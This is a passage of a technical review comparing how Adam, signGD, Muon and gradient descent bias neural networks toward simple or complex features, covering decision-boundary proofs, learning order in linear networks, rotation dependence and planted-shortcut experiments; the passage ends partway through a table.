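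The theorem is stated for $\omega\ge2$, but one step of the proof assumes $\omega\ge1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) gives the larger number as the condition. The theorem's conditions probably come from the method of proof, because Vasudeva and colleagues found the same three directions in an experiment where the conditions were not met. They trained 100 neurons for 20,000 steps using the exact average gradient, with $\omega=2$ and $\mu/\sigma=3$. Adam's neurons gathered along the two diagonals and (−1, 0), while GD's lay mostly along the first axis.

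### From neuron directions to a bent boundary

With learning rate $\eta$, each signGD step adds $(\eta,\eta)$ or $(\eta,-\eta)$ to a positive neuron and, on average, $(-\eta,0)$ to a negative one. In a wide network a quarter of all neurons lie on each diagonal and half point left. Leaving out common factors, the score is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1).$$

There are three cases:

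- If $x_1>0$, the last term is zero and at least one of the others is positive, so the score is positive.
- If $x_1<0$ and $|x_2|\le|x_1|$, the first two terms are zero and the score is negative.
- If $x_1<0$ and $|x_2|>|x_1|$, one of the first two terms equals $x_1+|x_2|$ and the last contributes $2x_1$, so the score is $3x_1+|x_2|$.

In the first two cases $3x_1+|x_2|$ has the same sign as the score, so the network computes $\mathrm{sign}(3x_1+|x_2|)$. The factor depends on the lengths of the neurons as well as their directions, and would be about 3.8 if all neurons were equally long.

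The point (−0.05, 0.3) lies slightly left of the vertical axis and level with the upper positive cluster. GD's rule depends only on $x_1=-0.05$ and predicts −1. SignGD's rule gives $-0.15+0.3=0.15$ and predicts +1. With $\sigma=0.2$, the Bayes rule gives $-0.10+0.21=0.11$ and also predicts +1.

The factor 3 comes from counting neurons and does not depend on the data, whereas the corresponding factor in the Bayes rule is $\omega$. SignGD's boundary therefore bends by the same amount whether the Bayes boundary is sharply bent or nearly straight.

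### Is the bent boundary more accurate?

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which $\mathrm{sign}(3x_1+|x_2|)$ has a lower test error than $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$. The noise in the two features can have different standard deviations, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$. With $\kappa=\sigma_x^2/\sigma_y^2$, the conditions are that $\omega$ lies between 2 and 12, $\kappa$ lies between $1/\omega^2$ and 1, and $\mu/\sigma_y\ge0.8\sqrt\kappa\,\omega$.

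This theorem compares two fixed rules, and its conditions and those of the signGD theorem never hold at the same time. With equal noise, this theorem requires $\mu/\sigma$ to be at least 1.6, while the signGD theorem allows at most 1.5. With unequal noise, the signGD theorem does not apply. The theorems therefore do not prove, for any single dataset, that signGD reaches a lower test error than GD.

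We can instead calculate the errors directly, and which rule is more accurate depends on $\omega$. With $\mu=0.3$, $\omega=2$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the straight rule misclassifies about 8% of inputs and the bent rule about 6%. DePavia and colleagues use $\omega\approx4.83$ and $\mu/\sigma=1.15$. These values meet all of the signGD theorem's conditions on the data, including the stricter one on $\omega$, but the straight rule now misclassifies 0.29% of inputs and the bent rule 0.33%. The bent rule does worse here because the best boundary is nearly straight and signGD's bends too far.

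Vasudeva and colleagues also interpret Theorem 3 as a result about distribution shift, since the ranking of the same two rules doesn't change as $\kappa$ varies. Varying $\kappa$ changes the spread and positions of the clusters, but both features still predict the label in the same way. The table shows the effect of stronger shifts, again with $\mu=0.3$, $\omega=2$ and $\sigma=0.2$ in training.

| Test data | Error of the straight rule | Error of the bent rule |
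|---|---|---|
| As in training | 8% | 6% |
| First feature weaker (positive centres move to $x_1=-0.05$) | 31% | 23% |
| First feature reversed ($x_1$ changes sign) | 92% | 85% |
| Second feature reversed (positive centre at $x_2=0$, negative ones at ±0.3) | 8% | 9% |

The bent rule helps most when the simple feature becomes less informative. It helps little when that feature reverses, because it still gives $x_1$ three times the weight of $|x_2|$. When the complex feature reverses instead, the straight rule is slightly better.

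### Adam with its moving averages switched on

SignGD is Adam without averaging, so the results so far don't show what effect averaging has. Theorem 4 covers Adam with $\beta_1=\beta_2\approx1$, which amounts to averaging all past gradients equally. To make the analysis possible, it assumes infinitely many neurons with small initial weights and no noise, which reduces the data to three points. It also requires $\omega$ to lie between about 1.47 and 2.41.

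For $\omega=2$, the theorem gives these results:

- With GD, half of the neurons point left and 35% point right. The remaining 15% point at one or other of the positive centres.
- With signGD, half point left, 20% point right and 30% lie on the diagonals.
- With Adam, the proportions are the same as with signGD, but half of the diagonal neurons may lean slightly away from the diagonal. They lie along $(s,\pm1)$ for some $s$ between 0.72 and 1.

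GD's boundary is therefore not quite straight on these data. Adding up the neurons as before gives approximately $17.7x_1+|x_2|=0$ for GD and $4.4x_1+|x_2|=0$ for signGD, while the best boundary is $2x_1+|x_2|=0$. All of these boundaries classify the three training points correctly, so their predictions differ only on other inputs.

GD learns a bent decision boundary here because, without noise, a neuron can be active on one positive cluster and inactive on the other. Training then moves the neuron's weights towards the centre of the first cluster. With Gaussian noise, some inputs from the other cluster always activate the neuron and move its weights back. Consistent with this, Vasudeva and colleagues find that the optimisers differ more on the noisy data.

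Neither theorem covers Adam's default settings. The evidence that averaging preserves the bend in the noisy case comes from experiments, most of which used $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.9999$.

### The measured gaps in accuracy

Vasudeva and colleagues compare Adam with GD on seven versions of the Gaussian dataset, and Adam's test accuracy is higher on all of them, by 0.20 to 0.62 percentage points. In the main experiment, with 5,000 training inputs, 1,000 neurons and the logistic loss, the gap is 0.32 points at comparable training loss. It grows to about 0.60 points when $\mu$ falls from 0.3 to 0.25. They don't report how much the gaps vary over repeated runs.

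The gaps are small partly because a straight boundary already does well. In the run with 100 neurons, where $\sigma=0.1$, the straight rule misclassifies 0.62% of inputs and the rule $\mathrm{sign}(3x_1+|x_2|)$ misclassifies 0.07%. The difference of 0.55 percentage points equals the gap that Vasudeva and colleagues measured, so the derived rules account for the result. Adam removes nearly nine in ten of GD's errors in this run, but accuracy rises only from 99.4% to 99.9%, and on a dataset built to show the difference. This is weak evidence of how large the gap would be elsewhere.

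When Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the main experiment with small batches of 50 inputs, Adam's boundary bent less than it did with full batches, but still more than SGD's. A likely reason for the smaller bend is that the vertical push is the weaker one, so its sign changes more often from batch to batch, which shrinks Adam's steps in that direction.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The linear loss matters most for the claim about GD. Under this loss, a positive input on the wrong side of the straight boundary gets no more weight in the gradient than one on the right side. Under the logistic loss, misclassified inputs get more weight, which can lead GD to bend its boundary once the easy inputs have small gradients. GD's boundary still stayed close to linear in the main experiment, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the logistic loss, and a longer run could in principle bend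 the boundary.

The exact shape of signGD's boundary depends on the fixed outer layer. The factor of 3 requires equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, with outer weights of the same size. If training changed the outer weights, the factor would change too. Vasudeva and colleagues also keep the outer layer fixed in their Gaussian experiments.

Small initial weights seem less important. Under the linear loss, the gradient for a neuron depends only on the direction of its weights, so large initial weights mainly delay the outcome. The delay could matter under a loss that levels off, because the network might fit the data before its neurons have turned very far.

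SignGD has a weakness that the two-feature analysis leaves out, which appears when there are extra features that contain only noise. The gradient formula also applies to these features, but their centres are at zero, so only its last term acts on them, and that term is weak. With $\mu=0.3$, $\omega=2$ and $\sigma=0.2$ in every feature, the term still reinforces whatever weight a positive neuron on the diagonal already has on a noise feature. Under GD, such weights barely change and become negligible compared with the first weight, but signGD takes full steps even when the gradient is small, so they grow as fast as the weights on the informative features. Wilson and colleagues exploited the same weakness in their linear example.

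The experiments with extra features only partly fit this account. With 20 features and $\mu=0.25$, Adam's lead was 0.20 points, a third of the lead with two features, although the network was also half as wide. With 100 features, the lead was between 0.52 and 0.62 points. In those runs, the noise features had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.2 and 0.15 for the informative ones, so they could do little harm.

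### Rotating the data

The two diagonals arise because signGD gives both coordinates steps of the same size, and they have no special meaning in the data. SignGD's result therefore depends on the choice of coordinate axes, while GD's does not. If we rotate all inputs and the initial weights together, GD's neurons and boundary rotate by the same angle. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, since squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. In general, only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves Adam's behaviour unchanged.

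DePavia and colleagues rotated the Gaussian dataset and found that Adam can then learn a straight boundary instead of a bent one. They prove that for any rotation angle up to 45° there is a version of the dataset on which signGD aligns every positive neuron with (1, 1) and every negative one with (−1, −1). The network then computes $\mathrm{sign}(x_1+x_2)$, whose straight boundary is the same at every angle. It coincides with GD's boundary at 45°. At smaller angles the two differ, and GD's is usually more accurate.

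Their experiment with a rotation of $\pi/32$, about 5.6°, shows how this happens. Before the rotation, the push on a positive neuron near the lower diagonal points about 4° below the horizontal, so signGD moves the neuron along (1, −1). The rotation turns the data upwards by 5.6°, and the push on a neuron on the lower diagonal of the new coordinates points about 1.5° above the horizontal. Both components of the push are now positive, so signGD moves the neuron along (1, 1) instead. The resulting boundary misclassifies about 3% of inputs on these data, compared with 0.3% for GD's.

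Adam behaved like signGD in the experiment. Gradient descent's boundary stayed straight even when DePavia and colleagues added bias terms and trained the outer layer, so neither the missing biases nor the fixed outer layer explains the result. However, they kept the linear loss throughout.

The theorem requires a larger $\omega$ for smaller angles, so it does not show that every small rotation is harmful on every dataset. In the experiment, $\omega$ was about 4.83, which is too small for the theorem to apply at 5.6°, but the boundary was still straight. With $\omega=2$ and $\mu/\sigma=1.5$, the gradient formula implies that signGD's positive neurons keep splitting between the two diagonals until the rotation reaches about 24°. The bend in Adam's boundary is most fragile when the vertical push is weak compared with the horizontal one, which is also when the best boundary is nearly straight.

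Changing coordinates can restore the bend. DePavia and colleagues sampled gradients at random weights, found the main directions in which they vary, and ran Adam with those directions as its axes. The boundary was then bent at every rotation angle they tried, and it rotated with the data. The method needed $\epsilon=3$ instead of the usual $10^{-8}$. Without the new axes, an $\epsilon$ this large made the boundary nearly straight even on unrotated data, as we would expect if the bend comes from dividing each coordinate's update by the size of its own gradient.

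Real datasets do not have a single correct set of axes. In an image, a shortcut may occupy a few pixels, like a coloured patch, or thousands, like a background. Adam's behaviour also depends on the axes of the hidden layers. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the weight space of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Random rotations made Adam train them less well, while some structured rotations preserved or even improved its performance. These experiments show that Adam's performance depends on the axes of a large network's weight space, but they did not test which features the network learns.

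## Proofs about the order in which features are learned

The second kind of simplicity bias concerns which features a network learns first, whereas the proofs so far concern the classifier it ends up with. The order matters if training stops early, or if the first features leave so few errors that the network hardly learns the others. Theorists understand this order best in linear networks with several layers. In these networks, GD learns strong features before weak ones, while some other optimisers learn them together.

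### The early experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, which measures how much of a network's performance a linear classifier can explain. The measure is the information that the network's predictions give about the labels, minus the information they still give once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance, while a random classifier of equal accuracy accounted for only 31%. So the network had learned something close to that linear rule, although its decision boundary may have been far from straight.

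The network also kept what it had learned first, as the linear classifier still explained just as much of its performance after the network had fitted all the training data. The paper treats this as a reason why SGD generalises well, but it is also a risk because, if the early rule is a shortcut, later training adds to it without replacing it. The experiments used only SGD, and the paper leaves open why the linear rule comes first.

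### Why gradient descent learns one component at a time

Deep linear networks offer an explanation. A two-layer linear network predicts $\hat y = VUx$, where the weight matrices $U$ and $V$ start close to zero. If the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the loss is squared error, the task splits into components that each link one input direction to one output direction. A component's strength $s$ measures how strongly its two directions are correlated. Every component is linear, so a "simple" solution here means one that uses few components.

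Let $u$ and $v$ be the weights that the two layers give to one component. The network has then learned an amount $\sigma = uv$ of it, and gradient flow changes the weights by

$$\frac{du}{dt}=v\,(s-uv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u\,(s-uv).$$

Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight as a factor, so both gradients are tiny when both weights are tiny. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle point: the gradient vanishes there, although the loss falls in some directions. If $u=v$, the equations combine into

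$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma\,(s-\sigma).$$

The amount learned therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate of $2s$, and levels off at $s$. This takes time proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the initial weights.

Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at $\sigma=10^{-6}$. By time 2.5 the network has learned 99% of the strong component and almost nothing of the weak one, and the loss has fallen from 8.5 to 0.5. The loss stays near that value until about time 5.5 because the network is close to a second saddle point, where it has learned only the strong component. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

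The pattern depends on small initial weights. If both components start at $\sigma=0.1$, the network has learned nearly half of the weak component by the time it has learned 99% of the strong one. The pattern also depends on having more than one layer. In a one-layer linear model with the same inputs, GD learns the same fraction of every component at any given time.

Theorists have proved less about nonlinear networks. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) prove that SGD moves from saddle to saddle in two-layer networks for a class of functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. They assume Gaussian inputs and a modified version of SGD. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that this saddle-to-saddle pattern holds throughout training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

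### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Muon removes the differences in size between gradient components that make GD learn in sequence. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size, called its singular value. This sum can be written as $G=ASB^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the sizes. Muon steps along $AB^\top$, which keeps the directions but sets every size to 1. In practice, it applies a fast approximation of this operation to a running sum of gradients, called momentum. Theorists study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which computes $AB^\top$ exactly and has no momentum.

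Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out how spectral gradient descent learns in linear networks. From weights near zero, $u$ and $v$ both grow at a constant rate until their product reaches $s$, so

$$\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

All components grow together, and the weak ones are learned first because their final values are smaller. The time to learn a component is proportional to $\sqrt s$. The table applies the formulas for both optimisers to strengths 4 and 1, with GD again starting at $\sigma=10^{-6}$. Times are comparable only within a row, because the learning rate has a different meaning for each optimiser.

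| Optimiser | Time to learn 99% of the strong component | Time to learn 99% of the weak component | Share of the slower component learned when the faster one reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| Spectral gradient descent | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

Adding layers brings the finishing times closer together under spectral gradient descent. With $L$ layers, the finishing times are proportional to $s^{1/L}$, so the strong component takes four times as long as the weak one in a one-layer model, twice as long with two layers and 1.4 times as long with four.

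These formulas assume that the weights start out aligned with the components. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, find that small random weights, which do not start out aligned, become aligned early in training. After that, growth is multiplicative under GD and additive under Muon. They support this with calculations and experiments but do not prove it rigorously.

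### How far the result extends to Adam

Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that Adam, like Muon, loses GD's simplicity bias. The mathematical link they give between the two is narrower, showing only that signGD follows exactly the same path as spectral gradient descent in a diagonal linear network. The weight matrices in such a network have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, so each component has its own weight in every layer. Taking the sign of each weight's gradient therefore has the same effect as making all the gradient's components equal in size.

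They give no such result for Adam in general. Adam rescales individual weights, which makes the components hard to track, and components that start out aligned with the weights may not stay aligned. A small example shows how much this can matter. Both matrices below have one component of size 10 and one of size 0.1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

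If the gradient is the first matrix, spectral gradient descent and signGD take the same step, in which both components have size 1. If it is the second, the spectral step still gives both components size 1, but signGD changes all four weights by the same amount because all four entries are positive. The signGD step then contains only the strong component, so it favours that component even more than a GD step does, in which the weak one is at least 1% as large. SignGD therefore learns components together only when they line up with individual weights. DePavia and colleagues found the same dependence on axes in the Gaussian data.

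For diagonal networks, the contrast with GD holds at any depth. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) analyses networks in which each component is a product of $L$ weights. If these weights are equal, a component of size $\sigma$ near zero grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/L}$ under gradient flow and $\sigma^{1-1/L}$ under the corresponding version of signGD. SignGD's exponent is always below 1, which means that the component escapes from zero in a limited time, however small the initial weights are. GD's exponent is 1 with two layers and higher with more, and at these values the escape time grows without limit as the initial weights shrink.

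Jacobs and colleagues point out that for diagonal networks the L∞ margin is the same at every depth, but the way signGD learns features depends on depth. The margin results therefore don't capture this effect of depth.

### Attention heads

Dragutinović and colleagues extend the comparison to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. An attention layer has several heads that do this in parallel. To make the mathematics tractable, the researchers study linear attention, which omits the usual nonlinear step. Each training sequence contains examples of a new linear rule, and the model must apply that rule to one further input.

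A head's contribution is a product of three weights, so it grows even more slowly from small values than a component in a two-layer network. Under GD, a head that starts with weights of size $\epsilon$ and handles an input direction with variance $\lambda$ stays near zero for a time of about $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon)$. GD therefore learns one head at a time. Under spectral gradient descent, all heads grow at the same rate, and in long sequences each finishes after a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. For variances of 4 and 1, the low-variance head stays near zero 16 times as long as the high-variance head under GD, but takes only 1.6 times as long to finish under spectral gradient descent. The high-variance head finishes first under GD because its weights grow faster from the start, and under spectral gradient descent because its final weight is smaller.

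The proof assumes one head for each input direction, already aligned to that direction. In a simulation with 20 heads and two directions, GD used no more heads than the task required, while the spectral method used all 20.

### Small batches can restore the sequence

The proofs for Muon, spectral gradient descent and signGD in this section use exact gradients, without the noise from training on small batches. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise can make Muon learn components in sequence again.

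This happens because noise makes the sign of a gradient random. Suppose the true gradients of two components are 4 and 1. Without noise, both have a sign of +1. If every batch adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the sign is often wrong, but less often for the larger gradient. The average signs are then 0.31 and 0.08, a ratio of almost four to one. Over many steps, the components therefore move nearly in proportion to their gradients, as they do under GD.

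For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sqrt{\sigma}\,(s-\sigma),$$

after a change of time scale that is the same for all components. Learning time is now proportional to $1/\sqrt s$, so the component with strength 4 takes half as long as the one with strength 1. With full batches it took twice as long. The two still overlap heavily: by the time the network has learned 99% of the strong component, it has learned 82% of the weak one. Extra layers separate them further. As the number of layers grows, the equation approaches the one for GD in a two-layer network.

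The derivation assumes that the noise is equally large in all directions and shrinks as the loss falls. Real batch noise is less uniform. When Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network with five components on one example at a time, Muon learned the components in a clearer sequence than the equation predicts. They suggest that the simplified noise model explains the difference.

Noise can also change the final function. Another experiment used a 20-layer diagonal network, trained on 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which affected the target. SignGD with full batches reached a low training loss but spread its weights over many irrelevant features. With one example per step, it recovered the five relevant ones. Adding artificial noise to the full-batch gradient had the same effect, so noise alone was enough to cause the improvement.

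The evidence from larger models is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which is higher when a weight matrix spreads its strength over more directions. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by at most 0.6%. Because the amount of text was fixed, the language model took fewer steps with larger batches, which could also affect the rank. A low rank at the end of training also doesn't show the order in which the model learned its features.

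A similar calculation applies to Adam, although Jacobs and Burkholz did not test it. If Adam averages over many noisy batches, its step is roughly the mean gradient divided by the root of the mean squared gradient. If two weights have mean gradients of 4 and 1, and the noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of 10, the steps are 0.37 and 0.10. If the noise is instead proportional to each weight's mean gradient, the steps are equal again.

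Proofs that use full batches may therefore exaggerate the difference between Adam and SGD in ordinary training. This fits the earlier findings that Adam can lose its L∞ bias when it trains on one example per step, and that its boundary on the Gaussian data bent less with small batches. But noise does not always remove the difference. When Dragutinović and colleagues trained on digit images in batches of 64, Muon still began to use a second, weaker feature earlier than SGD did.

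### Why the order does not settle robustness

In the two-layer example with strengths 4 and 1, GD and spectral gradient descent end at the same function, so the order of learning affects predictions only if training stops early. The two components predict different parts of the output, so learning one doesn't change the error on the other.

The order in which features are learned can affect the final function when the features predict the same thing. Suppose one feature equals $2y$ and another equals $y$, where $y$ is the label, and a two-layer diagonal network starts with $\sigma=10^{-6}$ for both. GD learns the stronger feature so much faster that the error is gone before the weaker one has grown much. The stronger feature then supplies 99.9% of the output, compared with 80% in a one-layer model. SignGD grows both equally, so the stronger feature supplies two thirds. Both two-layer networks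 still give the wrong answer if the stronger feature changes sign after the shift, so learning features together is not enough to make a network robust.

Robustness also depends on which feature is the shortcut. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues study images in which colour is both the shortcut and the dominant component, and they see equal learning as an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues show that SGD can have the advantage when the shortcut is weak. The theorems are consistent with both results, because a component's strength measures how well it predicts the training labels, not whether it will still predict them after a shift.

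The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing a dataset. A complex feature takes longer to describe, but saves space if it predicts the labels better. The saving grows with the number of examples, while the feature's description stays the same length. They therefore predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks did so on their partly synthetic benchmark. If the shortcut predicts every training label, however, the complex feature saves nothing, so more data of the same kind should not make the network switch.

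## Experiments in which Adam relies less than SGD on a planted shortcut

The proofs cover linear networks and small networks on idealised data. To find out which features other networks use, researchers plant a shortcut. They build a dataset in which an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label, train a network on it, and then break the link between the easy feature and the label in the test images. They can replace each image's easy feature with that of a randomly chosen image or of the opposite class, or blank it out. If accuracy collapses, the network was relying on the easy feature.

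The experimenter knows which feature is which, so if two optimisers score differently on such a test, this is good evidence that their networks use the features differently. The test does not show how common such data are in practice, because the experimenter also chose how easy, strong and reliable the shortcut is. These choices can change which optimiser does better, as happened when Dragutinović and colleagues varied the brightness of a planted pixel.

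### Networks that ignore the complex feature

Shah and colleagues built their first datasets from two kinds of coordinate. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a slab coordinate, the two classes occupy alternating intervals, so five intervals require four thresholds. One dataset has a linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates with five intervals each, and every coordinate predicts the label perfectly on its own.

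Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by randomising some of them, which meant replacing their values with values from other examples. They measured how well the network's scores then ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced this measure to 0.5, while randomising all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1 and hardly changed the distribution of scores. The result was the same with 249 slab coordinates and 2,000 neurons. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing.

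Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a two-layer network trained with large-batch GD. The data have one linear coordinate, one slab coordinate with three intervals, and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weight on the linear coordinate exceeds the weight on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. The Gaussian clusters that Vasudeva and colleagues analysed are a softened version of these data.

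SGD can rely on the simple feature even when it is less accurate than the complex ones. In another experiment, the linear coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy, while each slab coordinate allowed 100%. SGD-trained networks still scored about 95% on new data, and randomising the slab coordinates made no difference. The networks had fitted between 98% and nearly 100% of the training examples, so they probably memorised most of those that the linear coordinate could not classify. A search over the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change these results.

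The same pattern appeared in images. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with automobiles, and the other ones with trucks. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on it with SGD. Randomising the digit reduced the networks' ranking of the images to about chance, while randomising the photograph had no effect. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

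On the slab data, Adam relied on the simplest coordinate as heavily as SGD did. Shah and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers using SGD, Adam and RMSProp, on two slab datasets and with four nonlinearities. In all 24 combinations, randomising the simplest coordinate reduced the ranking score to between 0.495 and 0.502, while randomising the complex coordinates had no effect.

This result may not carry over to other data. The simplest coordinate predicted every training label, so a network could rely on it without misclassifying any training example. Shah and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the data, which mixes every coordinate into every input. DePavia and colleagues later showed that a rotation can remove the bend from Adam's boundary on Gaussian clusters, so Adam might have used the slabs if each slab coordinate had been a separate input. The comparison of optimisers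 did not include the images.

### A coloured patch in the corner of a digit

Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam relied clearly less than SGD on a coloured patch planted in MNIST images. One class was zeros with a red 2×2-pixel patch in the top left corner, and the other was ones and twos with a green patch. They trained a two-layer network with each optimiser until the loss reached 0.005. They then swapped the patch colours in the test images, so a network relying only on the patch would get every image wrong.

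| Optimiser | Accuracy with swapped colours | Agreement with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The last column compares each network's predictions with those of a linear classifier trained on the same task. Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that the network trained with Adam relies more on the digit and has a more complex decision boundary.

The accuracies support the conclusion about the digit, although the paper gives only one figure per optimiser and doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. If the test set keeps MNIST's usual proportions, about 69% of its images are ones and twos, so a network that always gave this answer would be slightly more accurate than the SGD-trained network.

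The agreement figures are weak evidence about the shape of the boundary. With two classes, exactly one of two classifiers is right whenever they disagree. SGD's network disagrees with the linear classifier on 4.5% of images, so the linear classifier's accuracy is between 62.1% and 71.1%. Adam's network disagrees with it on 16%, so its accuracy is at least 70%. The linear classifier must therefore be right on about 70% of images, and any classifier that is right on 86% must disagree with it on at least about 15%. A different linear rule that gave more weight to the digit would disagree just as often as Adam's network.

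A linear rule can distinguish most zeros from ones and twos, so a bent boundary may not be necessary here. Digits are the complex feature in this experiment, although they are the simple one in MNIST-CIFAR. The patch and the digit differ in how they are spread over the inputs. The patch occupies four perfectly informative pixels, while the digit covers hundreds of pixels that are each only partly informative. With Adam's nearly equal steps, the many digit pixels can together outweigh the patch, as the four weak features outweighed the strong one in the earlier illustration.

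If this explanation is right, equal steps should help less when the shortcut covers as many pixels as the core feature. One experiment gives some support for this, though it used the sign-based optimiser Signum instead of Adam. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues coloured the digits' own pixels, so that colour matched the label in 99% of training images. Signum and a form of momentum descent with a fixed overall step length both took much longer than Muon to improve on digits in the unusual colour. The researchers attribute Muon's lead to its learning components equally.

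### Digits stacked on photographs

In their MNIST-CIFAR experiments, Vasudeva and colleagues weakened the shortcut by making the digit match the label in only 95% or 99% of the training images, while the photograph always matched it. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations of digit and vehicle. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, from random weights, using one learning rate for each optimiser, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer on balanced data.

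| Network and reliability of the digit | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group | SGD, decoded | Adam, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | 0.81% | 14.17% | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-34, 95% | 0.24% | 9.60% | 59.25% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 60.42% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34, 99% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 47.60% | 69.11% |

At 95%, Adam's worst-group accuracy is higher than SGD's, but 14.17% is still far below the 50% that guessing would give. The network got about 86% of the images in that group wrong, presumably because it followed the digit. At 99%, both optimisers fail almost completely. Adam therefore reduces reliance on the shortcut in these experiments but does not make the network robust.

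Adam's advantage is more consistent in decoded accuracy, where it ranges from 11 to 23 percentage points. SGD's networks had also learned something about the vehicles. With ResNet-18 and a 95% reliable digit, SGD's network contained enough information to classify 71% of the worst group correctly, but its original last layer used hardly any of it. Retraining that layer adds about 70 points for both optimisers, so Adam's network had learned more about the vehicles but was no better at using that information.

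Shah and colleagues found that networks relied entirely on the digit when it was always right, whereas here even the networks trained with SGD learned something about the vehicles. The obvious explanation is that the digit was sometimes wrong here, so a network that followed it was penalised on those images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of automobiles and trucks. If all of them are used for training, the digit is wrong on about 500 images when it is 95% reliable and on about 100 when it is 99% reliable.

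Vasudeva and colleagues also tested the networks on images with a black top half in place of the digit. With ResNet-18 at 95%, worst-group accuracy was 1.66% for SGD and 20.63% for Adam. Adam again does better, but the low scores are harder to interpret. No training image has a black top half, and a network that gives the same answer for every such image scores zero in its worst group even though it has no digit to follow.

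In a later experiment with ResNet-34 at 95%, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues tried several learning rates and momentum settings for each optimiser. Adam's decoded accuracy was again much higher than SGD's. Muon and Shampoo, another optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices, also did much better than SGD. Muon was ahead of Adam early in training, but the two ended at similar levels. The two papers share some authors, so this is not an independent replication, but trying several learning rates makes it less likely that the first result was due to a poor choice for SGD.

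### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

A reliable shortcut can slow the learning of the core feature just by reducing the loss. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived the size of this effect. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and part of the network has already learned it as well as possible. The gradient from which the rest of the network learns the core feature is then $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without a shortcut.

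Under the logistic loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. When $\lambda=0.99$, a network that has learned the shortcut gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.01 on ordinary examples and 0.99 on exceptions, so the average contribution is $0.99\times0.01+0.01\times0.99=0.0198$. Without a shortcut, an untrained network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the average contribution is 0.5. The shortcut therefore reduces the core feature's gradient to about 4% of what it would otherwise be.

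Qiu and colleagues derived this for GD, but a rough calculation extends it to Adam. With full batches, Adam's steps do not shrink, because they do not depend on the gradient's overall scale. With small batches, the gradient size that Adam divides by depends mostly on the variation between examples. The root mean square of the contributions at $\lambda=0.99$ is $\sqrt{0.99\times0.01^2+0.01\times0.99^2}\approx0.0995$, and dividing 0.0198 by this gives about 0.2. In general the factor is $\sqrt{4\lambda(1-\lambda)}$, the square root of the factor for SGD.

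| Reliability of the shortcut | SGD | Adam, very noisy batches | Adam, full batches |
|---|---|---|---|
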